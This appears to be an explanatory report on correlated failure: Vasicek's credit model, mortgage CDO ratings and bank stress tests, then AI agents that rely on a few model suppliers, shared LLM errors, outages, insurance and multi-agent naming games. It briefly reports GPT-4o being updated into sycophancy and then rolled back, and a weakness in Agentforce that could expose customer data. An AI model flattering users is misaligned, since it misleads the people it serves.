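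A fairer test would be to publish, every quarter and for many countries, the share of model runs that end in a collapse, and compare it with the crises that follow. If the forecast were a 3% chance of a crisis per year in each of 38 countries, there should be about one crisis a year among them. But crises tend to hit many countries at once, so even this test would take decades to show whether the 3% was right.

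## Mortgage securities and defaults that came together

A bank that prepares only for average losses can fail in a bad year, so lenders need to forecast extreme losses. By the early 2000s they had a simple model for doing this with a large portfolio of loans, and rating agencies used versions of it to grade securities built from mortgages. Many securities with the highest grade, AAA, later lost more than half their value.

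### Pools and tranches

A bank can pool many loans and sell claims on the repayments. If all the claims are equal, each is as risky as the average loan. The bank can instead sell *tranches*, claims ranked by the order in which they absorb losses. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only once the tranches below it are worthless. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a set of tranches backed by a pool of bonds, loans or other tranches.

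*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains this with two bonds that each pay $1 but have a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The senior tranche pays $1 unless both bonds default. If the bonds default independently, the tranche fails 1% of the time. If they always default together, it fails 10% of the time and is no safer than a single bond. The pool loses 10% on average in both cases, so a correct forecast of the average loss doesn't show how risky the senior tranche is.

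### Vasicek's model of a large portfolio

Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, assumes that a borrower defaults if its assets are worth less than its debt when the loan falls due. Borrower i's fortunes are

Xᵢ = √ρ·Y + √(1 − ρ)·Zᵢ

where Y is a factor that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and Zᵢ is private to borrower i, such as a fire at its factory. The factors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A borrower defaults if Xᵢ falls below a cutoff, chosen so that this happens with probability p. The number ρ is the *asset correlation*, the correlation between two borrowers' fortunes.

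Once Y is known, only private luck remains, and it averages away in a large portfolio. The share of loans that default is then

defaulting share = N[(N⁻¹(p) − √ρ·Y)/√(1 − ρ)]

where N(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x, and N⁻¹ reverses this. Take an average default rate of 1% and an asset correlation of 0.2. One draw in 100 is below −2.3263, and one in 1,000 is below −3.0902. In the one-in-a-thousand bad state, the expression in brackets is therefore

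(−2.3263 + 0.4472 × 3.0902)/0.8944 ≈ −1.0558

and N(−1.0558) is about 14.6%. If 10,000 loans defaulted independently, the share in an equally rare state would be about 1.3%. Ordinary years give little warning, since fewer than 1% of loans default in about seven years out of ten.

The average and standard deviation together aren't enough either. The standard deviation of the defaulting share is about 1.5 percentage points. A bell curve with that spread would put the share exceeded one time in a thousand at 5.8%, but the true distribution has a much longer tail.

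The effective-number formula uses the correlation between default outcomes, which is different from asset correlation. In this example the correlation between outcomes is only about 0.024, because two borrowers whose assets are weakly correlated rarely both fall below such a low cutoff. An analyst who measured 0.024 from default records and used it as the asset correlation ρ would forecast 3.1% defaults in the one-in-a-thousand state instead of 14.6%.

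The size of the portfolio hardly matters. With Vasicek's correction for a limited number of loans, the 14.6% becomes 15.1% for 100 loans. Differences among loans may not matter much either. Vasicek compared the formula with a detailed simulation of a real bank's 479 loans and found a reasonably good fit in the tail, even though the loans had very different sizes and default probabilities and depended on 14 shared factors. The comparison shows that the simplifications introduce little error, but it doesn't show that normal distributions describe real crises, because the simulated losses also came from a model.

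### How small errors grow

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and a defaulting bond lost half its value. The middle, or mezzanine, tranche of each pool absorbed losses between 6% and 12% of the pool, and the senior tranche absorbed anything beyond that. Coval and colleagues then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided them into tranches at the same percentages, creating a CDO made of pieces of other CDOs.

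They graded each tranche by its chance of a loss, then changed one assumption at a time:

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation 40%, not 20% | Correlation 60% | Default rate 7.5%, not 5% | Default rate 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mezzanine | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| Senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| Re-pooled mezzanine | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale |
| Re-pooled senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

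When the default rate doubled to 10%, the expected payoff fell by 0.01% for the original senior tranche, 8% for the original mezzanine tranche and 50% for the re-pooled mezzanine tranche. At a default rate of 12.5%, even the re-pooled senior tranche fell from AAA to B (ignoring plus and minus signs).

The re-pooled securities are fragile because each mezzanine tranche is thin. A tranche loses nothing if 12 of its 100 bonds default and everything if 24 do. Pooling 40 such tranches helps only if they fail at different times. Coval and colleagues assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated. This is the most favorable case for re-pooling, except for one in which pools offset one another.

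Their correlation percentages are not on the same scale as Vasicek's ρ. They report a 2% chance of loss for the original mezzanine tranche, but an asset correlation of 0.2 would make it roughly 9%. The table is therefore a better guide to which securities are fragile than to how much correlation it takes to ruin them.

A rating also leaves out the economic conditions in which a security is likely to default. A company can fail in a good year because of a bad product, but a senior tranche of a large pool fails almost only when the whole economy is doing badly, which is when its owner can least afford the loss.

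### Ratings and realized losses

Fitch, one of the three main rating agencies, estimated from historical data that only 0.19% of the bonds it rated AAA defaulted within ten years. By mid-2007 about 37,000 structured securities in the United States had the top rating. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) traced 727 CDOs built largely from mortgage securities and issued between 1999 and 2007. It estimated that investors would lose $420 billion of the $641 billion they had put in, and most of that loss had already occurred by March 2011. Senior AAA tranches lost 55% on average, junior AAA tranches lost 80%, and lower-rated tranches lost more than 90%.

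These losses are weaker evidence against the ratings than they seem. If one shared factor caused them, they are closer to one observation than to hundreds, and a single disaster could in principle be very bad luck. How the agencies produced the ratings is stronger evidence against them.

Early CDOs held many kinds of debt, but by 2006 they consisted mostly of bonds backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. The rating agencies still counted diversification in a CDO's favor, for example when its bonds came from different dealers. But dealers had already spread each mortgage pool across the country because the agencies gave better ratings for doing so. This made each pool less vulnerable to a local slump but more like the other pools. CDOs also shared bonds. Cordell and colleagues found that dealers used 5,496 BBB-rated subprime bonds 36,901 times, either directly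 or through contracts that tracked their losses.

The agencies also did not always follow their models. Griffin and Tang found that if one agency had applied its own model and standards, its AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average. The agency made adjustments that raised the ratings, and the CDOs with larger adjustments later performed worse.

### House prices or correlation

Some people reply that the main error was assuming that house prices would keep rising, and that the correlation formula had little to do with it. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a March 2007 call with Fitch. According to the investor, Fitch said its model assumed that house prices would grow by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years, and that it would break down completely with a lasting decline of 1% to 2%. Barnett-Hart (2009), in *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, likewise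 attributes the losses mainly to low-quality housing debt from 2006 and 2007.

But house prices are a shared factor, so leaving out a fall in prices also distorts the estimated correlation between defaults. Suppose 3% of mortgages default when prices rise and 25% when they fall, and that within each case they default independently. An analyst with data only from rising years will estimate a default rate of 3% and a correlation of zero, both correct for those years. If prices fall one time in ten, the true average is 5.2%, and defaults are correlated.

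A higher correlation alone would not have fixed the model. With the average default rate held at 3%, Vasicek's formula gives at most 8.4% defaults in the one-in-ten state for any correlation ρ, far short of 25%.

For CDOs, though, the correlation between pools mattered a great deal, because a CDO made of BBB bonds could deserve an AAA rating only if the pools behind those bonds failed separately. In early 2007 most analysts expected subprime pools to lose 3% to 5%. According to Cordell and colleagues, the average pool could lose 23% before its AAA bonds lost anything, but a loss of 8% would wipe out its BBB bonds. Two years later, US regulators' baseline forecast was that banks' subprime mortgages would lose 15% to 20% in 2009 and 2010. Losses of that size would leave the typical AAA mortgage bond intact but wipe out BBB bonds in nearly every pool at once.

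### Choosing the shock

Bank regulators responded with stress tests, in which they choose a severe common shock and compute each bank's losses if it happens. In Vasicek's terms, they set Y instead of estimating how often each value of Y occurs. An AI developer could similarly give all its agents the same faulty update in a trial and count the failures.

In February 2009, US regulators began testing the 19 bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) describes the procedure:

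1. Regulators specified two paths for the economy through 2010. The baseline followed professional forecasts. On the adverse path, unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010 instead of 8.8%, and house prices fell by 22% and then 7% instead of 14% and then 4%.
2. Each bank estimated its losses on both paths, starting from common ranges for each type of loan. Banks with large trading businesses also applied the market shocks of late 2008.
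3. More than 150 supervisors, examiners and economists checked the estimates against the details of each bank's loans and against their own models.
4. Regulators worked out how much more capital each bank needed in order to end 2010 on the adverse path with a safe margin. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and creditors lose anything.

The amount of capital a bank needed did not depend on the probability of the adverse path. The Federal Reserve gave rough odds only to show that the path was plausible. Past forecasting errors implied about a 10% chance of unemployment as high as in that path, so the test was much milder than one based on a one-in-a-thousand state.

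The Federal Reserve published the results in May 2009. On the adverse path, the 19 banks would lose $599 billion over two years. Their loans would lose 9.1% of their value, more than in the worst two years of the 1930s. Nine banks had enough capital, and the other ten were short by $185 billion in total. Merging the 19 balance sheets into one representative bank would have given a shortfall of only about $70 billion, ignoring taxes and dividends, because one bank's spare capital would have covered another's losses. By the time the results appeared, asset sales, other transactions and better earnings had reduced the ten banks' need to $75 billion.

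The results do not show how accurate the loss estimates were. *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C* (Ross, Rhee and Metrick, 2015) explains that the Treasury wanted to restore public confidence in the banks so that they would lend again. The Treasury had also promised capital to eligible banks that needed it, which would have reassured investors even if the estimates were poor.

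The consultancy Federal Financial Analytics noted at the time that critics often called the adverse path too weak. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the adverse path's 8.9%, but the 2010 rate of 9.6% was below the path's figure for that year.

A more basic weakness is that regulators fix the path of the economy in advance. In a real crisis, banks that lose money sell assets and lend less, which deepens other banks' losses. The 2009 test also valued most loans by what borrowers would eventually repay rather than by what the loans would fetch in a hurried sale, so it could not produce a fire-sale panic like the one that brought down the shadow banks.

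A stress test also covers only the shock that its designers chose. In the 2026 test (Federal Reserve, 2026), unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices fall by 58%. The 32 banks together lose $708 billion, but all stay above the required minimums. Interest rates fall in both this scenario and the 2025 one, so neither test would expose a bank that could fail because of rising rates, as Silicon Valley Bank did in 2023.

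The Federal Reserve has proposed changes in response to two other complaints. It would average the results of two consecutive tests to keep capital requirements from jumping each year. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (Federal Reserve, 2025), it also invited the public to comment on its models, which could help outsiders find mistakes. But banks that know the models in detail can move into whatever assets the models treat most leniently. If many banks choose the same assets, a fall in their price becomes a new common shock that the test underestimates.

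## Many AI agents built on few language models

AI agents run by different companies may be less independent than they look, because the companies mostly rent the underlying language models from a few suppliers. Subprime bonds from different dealers had a similar weakness, since they turned out to depend on the same house prices. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, that over 80% of deployments depend on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A deployment of 10,000 agents may therefore behave like a much smaller number of independent ones. How much smaller depends on how similar the models' mistakes are and on what else the agents share.

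### Models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard (12,032 multiple-choice questions) and of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard (14,042 questions). They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fit the job description in 1,800 pairs.

For each pair of models, one study took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. On Helm, every question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average agreement was 60%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten choices, random choice would give 13% agreement, and the average was 42%.

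Models from the same company agreed more often, but this added only 2 percentage points on Helm, and accuracy mattered more. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of the questions they both miss, while two that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%. A developer who combines the best models of two rival companies may therefore get less variety than one who combines two mediocre models from one company. This may be partly because accurate models mostly miss questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally attractive.

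They also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each use a different model to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms each picked a quarter of applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. With 20 language models, about 20% got none, roughly the same as if five or six firms had picked at random. This doesn't show that the models share flaws, since 20 excellent recruiters would also reject many of the same people.

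### Ten agents worth 1.4 forecasters

The figure of 60% covers only questions that both models missed, so it doesn't show how often models fail together. The effective-number formula needs the correlation between their failures, which Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured directly. Ten agents, all running Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70, so the effective number of forecasters was

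10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10/7.3 ≈ 1.4

Adding agents cannot raise this above 1/0.70, or 1.43. Begin and colleagues tested markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, and accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, compared with 70% for a single agent.

The agents could see the market price before betting, so they might have been following one another. But when Begin and colleagues ran agents separately, using four families of small models, the errors of agents built on the same model still had an average correlation of 0.68.

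Much of this correlation seems to come from preference optimization, a stage of training that pushes a model toward the kinds of answers raters prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one about nine times as large. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. Its copies became more consistent, which helps on questions the model usually gets right but leaves fewer copies that give a different answer on the rest.

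The figure of 1.4 may not apply to current models or ordinary tasks, because the models were small and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Copies of a model are especially likely to share these misconceptions.

### Forecasts from three companies

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three are far behind the models of late 2026. Each model gave probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. The average was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

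At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation alone doesn't justify Spiro's description of the three models as "a single oracle with noise". Two perfect forecasters who both know that an event has a 70% chance will both have an error of −0.3 if it happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. Neither has made a mistake, but their errors have a correlation of 1 because they are predicting the same uncertain event.

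The Metaculus community's forecasts give a rough idea of how much error was unavoidable. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, so unpredictable events account for at most about half of the models' squared error. If all of the community's error is treated as unavoidable, what remains of the three models' errors still has a correlation of roughly 0.5, which would make the models worth about 1.5 independent forecasters. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research on different questions.

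### Hard questions or shared flaws

Questions with fixed answers raise a similar problem, because some are hard for everyone. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the analyst expected and which questions and models they included. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the study by Kim and colleagues that it reexamines.

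Suppose two models each miss 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and their errors are independent within each group. If half the questions are hard, each model misses 30% overall. Both miss 1% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. An analyst who knew only the 30% error rate and assumed the errors were independent across all questions would expect both to miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The correlation between their errors is (0.13 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.19, even though neither model influences the other and they have no flaw in common.

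The estimate changes with the mix of questions:

| Hard questions in the test | Both wrong, expected from accuracy alone | Both wrong in fact | Correlation | Ten such models count as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 0.12 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 9.0% | 13.0% | 0.19 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 | 10 |

An analyst who allows for each question's difficulty finds no excess agreement in any row.

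Jo and colleagues adjusted the leaderboard data in this way, using a standard model from educational testing that gives every question a difficulty and every language model an ability. On Helm, most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. They also prove that an analyst can always make the correlation disappear by choosing a baseline flexible enough to explain any pattern of agreement as independent behavior.

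But the adjustment can also hide a real problem, because the analyst estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models tend to miss the same questions, those questions look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement among them. When they also used other companies' models to estimate difficulty, they found excess agreement among the OpenAI models. In the extreme case, where all the agents are copies of a single model, every question that the model tends to miss looks hard, so the adjustment removes the correlation completely, even if 40 copies are no more accurate than one.

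Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the Helm models share flaws or only find the same questions hard. The Hugging Face data provide clearer evidence of some shared flaws. After the adjustment, those models still form two clusters, which match who developed the models better than what kinds of question they are good at.

If two models check the same work and 13% of errors get past both, a developer counts the same number of failures whether the models share a flaw or the errors are hard to catch. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a different model can help with a blind spot that only some models have, but not with an error that every model misses.

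The effective number of independent agents also depends on whether the agents face the same task. Suppose 10,000 copies of the model in the example each draw their own task at random, half of them hard. Their failures are then independent, and the share that fails stays near 30%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. If all 10,000 receive the same task, about 10% or about 50% of them fail, and the effective number is 5. The same deployment can therefore behave like 10,000 independent agents on an ordinary day and like five on a day when every agent reads the same misleading web page. Developers will be too pessimistic about ordinary days if they measure correlations on a shared test, and too optimistic about days with a shared input if they measure them in logs of separate tasks.

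### Large firms and large suppliers

Some shocks affect every agent that uses a given supplier's models, whatever the agent's task. In 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change about a week later after many users found the model sycophantic. The effect of such a shock on a whole population of agents depends on the supplier's market share.

Economists have studied the same problem for firms. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) gives the example of a million firms of equal size whose growth rates are independent, each with a standard deviation of 12%. The standard deviation of total growth is then 12%/√1,000,000, or 0.012%, which is too small for shocks to single firms to cause booms and recessions. Many economists concluded that shocks to the whole economy must cause them.

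Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that this argument fails if a few firms are very large. In general,

standard deviation of the total = σ × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

where σ is the standard deviation of one firm's growth and the w's are the firms' shares of total sales. Suppose the second-largest firm is half as big as the largest, the third is a third as big, and so on down to the millionth. The standard deviation of the total is then about 1.1%, roughly 90 times the figure for equal firms. With ten million firms it would still be 0.9%. Gabaix estimates that shocks specific to the 100 largest US firms explain about one-third of the variation in the country's output growth.

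Now suppose 50% of a population of AI agents use one supplier's model, 30% use another's and 20% use a third's. Each supplier has independent shocks that move the failure rate of its own agents with a standard deviation of s. The standard deviation for the whole population is

s × √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = s × √0.38 ≈ 0.62s

The number of agents does not appear in this formula. If s is 2 percentage points, supplier shocks alone give a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Independent failures at a rate of 1% have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points for 10,000 agents and 0.01 points for a million. The suppliers are equivalent to 1/0.38, or 2.6, independent suppliers of equal size. If their shocks have a pairwise correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation from supplier shocks rises from 0.62s to 0.79s.

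A mean-field model can handle this if it has a group of agents for each supplier and a shock for each group.

Three equal suppliers would give a standard deviation of 0.58s, only slightly less than the 0.62s for shares of 50/30/20, but they would make losing half the agents at once much rarer. Suppose each supplier is down on 1% of days, independently of the others. With shares of 50/30/20, at least half the agents stop on about one day in 100, because an outage at the largest supplier is enough. With equal shares, at least two suppliers must be down at once, which happens on about one day in 3,400. A developer who can tolerate losing a third of its agents but not half should therefore pay close attention to the largest supplier's share.

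### Outages that overlap

These calculations assume that suppliers fail independently. On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at overlapping times. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that a routing error at OpenAI kept some users out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for 34 minutes, and that a second period of errors followed later. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that affected several Claude models, including other companies' software that connects to them. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing center, and some of its services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India.

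The public evidence doesn't show whether the outages had a common cause, though rival suppliers can share equipment. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in June that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for a SpaceX data center. That data center is in Memphis, as was the outage for which SpaceXAI apologized to its "compute partners", but neither company has confirmed a connection with Anthropic's problem. No public evidence links OpenAI's routing error to Memphis.

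Coincidence is hard to rule out when three companies have serious incidents on the same day. If each company has a serious incident on one day in 20, independently of the others, all three will have one on the same day about once in 22 years. If the rate is one day in eight, this will happen about every 17 months. An analyst would need careful records of each company's incidents to tell which rate applies.

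Agents can also stop working when a supplier other than the model provider fails. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, affected thousands of companies and millions of people. CRN's *Amazon’s Outage Root Cause, $581M Loss Potential And ‘Apology’* traces it to two automated systems that updated the same data at once. Other software could no longer find the address of a widely used AWS database. Several other AWS services depend on that database, so they failed too (InfoQ, 2025). The risk analytics firm CyberCube estimated insured losses of up to $581 million.

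A company that had split its agents among three model suppliers but kept all its task queues in that database could still have lost every agent at once. An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with market shares for cloud providers and other shared services, and examine the most concentrated one most closely. Trout and colleagues estimate that AWS, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud capacity that AI agents run on.

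### Whether several suppliers help

Using several suppliers can keep some agents running when one supplier fails. According to Trout and colleagues, most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider, so an outage at one would not stop all their products. But the backup providers may not have enough capacity if everyone switches at once. If three suppliers hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, and the largest fails and all its customers switch, combined demand on the other two doubles. Trout and colleagues want standard rules for rerouting requests so that one failure doesn't overload the remaining suppliers.

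A developer might also hope that one supplier's model will catch another's mistakes. Mixing models does raise the effective number, though not by much:

| Agents | Average error correlation | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten with the same model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Ten with different models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Three developers' models, forecasting (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

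The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same kind of question. Begin and colleagues tested only four model families, so the figure for ten different models is a projection from the average correlation between pairs. When they mixed Llama with the Chinese model Qwen2.5, the effective number was about 2.3.

A higher effective number of independent models doesn't guarantee better answers. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), seven models had an average error correlation of 0.285, making them equivalent to 2.6 independent models. Taking the most common answer gave 88.6% accuracy, but the best model alone scored 95.3%. The weaker models sometimes outvoted the best one, and the test counted ties as errors. When the best model was wrong, at least one other was often right, but voting failed to make use of this. *Wavering Oracles* recommends collecting independent answers and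 then examining the disagreements.

Results are similar for programming. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems in five programming languages. Majority voting improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent, and no combination of models beat the best single model. Different models still failed together less often than repeated attempts by one model.

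A model's supplier is a poor guide to whether its mistakes will differ from another model's. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a system in which one model judges claims and another audits the result. Its designers expected an auditor from Google's Gemma family to share fewer errors with a Qwen judge than another Qwen model would, but it did not. The audit raised accuracy by 10 points when the auditor's errors were least like the judge's, and by 3 points when they were most alike. This is weak evidence because only six combinations were tested, but it agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that a model's accuracy can matter more than which company made it.

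*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise finds that when models judge other models' answers, a judge's family doesn't consistently predict which other judges will share its errors. Dropping one cluster of similar judges would have corrected the verdict in 150 of 319 cases where the panel's majority was wrong, but someone using the panel would have to know which cluster to drop.

Simpler methods have given mixed results. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, and the error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. In the programming study, different prompting strategies made almost no difference. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point did little to improve the panel of judges.

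Choosing models whose errors are less alike can also mean choosing less accurate ones. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different company, although those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that choosing the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be the better addition, but beyond some point adding models stops helping because they all tend to fail on the same questions. A developer therefore has to measure both accuracy and shared errors on its own tasks, which it can do by giving all the candidate models the same test.

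### Insuring against correlated failures

An insurer can pay for many small, independent losses out of steady premiums, but a single event that produces claims from thousands of customers could bankrupt it. Insurers call the risk of such an event *accumulation risk*. Trout and colleagues, who include AI researchers and employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, describe several ways in which AI agents create it. A supplier can introduce a flaw into a model, or researchers can find a weakness in a popular tool. For example, researchers found a weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce that could expose customer data in all agents built on it. A court ruling that expands liability for AI could increase claims from customers of every supplier at once, so spreading agents among suppliers doesn't protect against it.

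Insurers that knowingly cover AI agents mostly limit this risk by excluding large outages at model suppliers and capping payments at tens of millions of dollars. But Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in ordinary policies that neither mention nor price that exposure. Insurers may therefore owe money for correlated AI failures under policies written for other risks.

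Trout and colleagues want risk modelers to build catastrophe scenarios like those for hurricanes and cyberattacks, including estimates of the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years. Such estimates will depend heavily on judgment, because AI agents have existed for only a few years and change every few months. Vasicek's model shows how badly modelers can underestimate such rare losses when they assume too low a correlation. Trout and colleagues reply that insurers of nuclear power were rating accident risk accurately by the 1970s with very little data, partly because they employed engineers and inspected plants. The lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in showing that AI agents are insurable, though the report describes the obstacles frankly.

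A scenario with a fixed shock, like those in bank stress tests, would not require a probability. An insurer could assume that the largest model supplier is down for three days, or that a faulty update goes unnoticed for a week, and add up the claims. Trout and colleagues call on the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, and on the council that oversees the Lloyd's insurance market to commission or encourage such scenarios. A House of Commons committee has made a similar call. Trout and colleagues also suggest that the supervisors set a date by which insurers must stop covering AI risks without saying so.

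An insurer can add up the claims only if it knows which customers depend on which suppliers. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents rely on the same model suppliers, cloud providers or tools. Their figure of over 80% for three model suppliers describes the whole market, and a particular insurer's customers could be far more concentrated among a few suppliers. Insurers could start by asking every customer which suppliers its agents use and which of those suppliers it could do without for a day.

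## Language models choosing a shared word

AI agents can also come to behave alike because they influence one another. Researchers study this with the *naming game*, in which agents meet in pairs and try to say the same word, with nobody organizing the group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to compare what one language model prefers with what groups of its copies agree on. One agent's preference often predicted the group's choice poorly. A mean-field model predicted the choice well for large groups but not for small ones.

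### Rules of the game

All the agents in a group are copies of the same model, and they choose between two words, such as "man" and "woman". Each interaction has four steps:

1. The computer picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a word without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ.
4. Each agent adds both words and the result to its memory, which holds its last five interactions.

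Every agent starts with an empty memory. The prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a larger group, so no agent is trying to make the whole group agree. Agreement still spreads because an agent whose recent partners mostly said "woman" can expect to score more by saying "woman" too. Flint and colleagues counted a group as having agreed once at least 98% of its recent interactions were matches.

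### Three gaps between one agent and a group

Flint and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on eleven word pairs related to social stereotypes. For each combination, they simulated 1,000 runs with 24 agents. They then compared the share of runs that each word won with the probability that an agent with an empty memory would choose it. Llama shows all three kinds of gap they found:

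- Amplified preference: a single agent leans toward "Mexican" over "American", and groups choose "Mexican" more often than a single agent does.
- Preference from neutrality: a single agent is indifferent between "White" and "African", but groups favor "African".
- Reversed preference: a single agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups settle on "gay".

The reversal appears only in groups of six or more, so a test with five agents would have missed it. Similar agents can also form groups that behave very differently. Single agents of all four models have nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 settle on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settle on "his".

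### A table in place of the language model

In a group of 10,000, one round of 10,000 interactions requires 20,000 answers from the language model, and a study needs many rounds and many runs. Flint and colleagues avoided querying the model during each run by querying it in advance on every possible memory and storing the probability that it would choose each word. An interaction can leave four records, since the agent and its partner each said one of two words. With up to five interactions in memory, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. Simulated agents then look up their current memory in this table and draw a word at random with the stored probability. According to Quadir's announcement for City St George's, University of London, the team simulated groups of up to a million agents.

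In the preprint of the same paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) report checking the shortcut by having Phi-4, with a memory of three interactions, answer 1,000 times for each of the 64 full memories. Its answers differed from the stored probability at the 5% significance level in 4 of the 64 cases, when about three such differences would be expected by chance. They also ran groups of real language models for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results were close to the simulated ones. This check is weaker because, with only 20 or 50 runs per group size, it could miss a difference of ten percentage points when outcomes are evenly split.

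The shortcut works because the task is tiny. With ten words instead of two, an interaction could leave 100 different records, and five interactions would allow about ten billion possible memories. The model must also name its word before giving any reasons, whereas many agents now reason at length before they act.

### The forecast for an infinite group

The same table supplies everything needed for a mean-field model. Write x_k for the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) for the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Flint and colleagues' rate equation is

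dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j)

The first term represents agents with memory k that play again and so replace that memory. The second represents agents that arrive at memory k from any memory, including k itself. The product xᵢxⱼ is the chance that two randomly paired agents have memories i and j.

A smaller game shows how the equation can produce a reversal. Suppose agents remember only their last interaction. After a match they repeat the word, and after a mismatch they say A with a probability of 30%. An agent with an empty memory says A 60% of the time. If a is the share of all choices that are A, two partners both say A with probability a² and differ with probability 2a(1 − a). The rate equation becomes

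da/dt = −a + a² + 0.3 × 2a(1 − a) = −0.4a(1 − a)

where one unit of time is one interaction per agent. The right side is negative for every mixed group, so A keeps losing ground. It starts with 60% of choices and has about 3% after ten interactions per agent. A developer who tested only new agents would forecast that A wins, because such a test measures the first choice and not the reaction to a mismatch.

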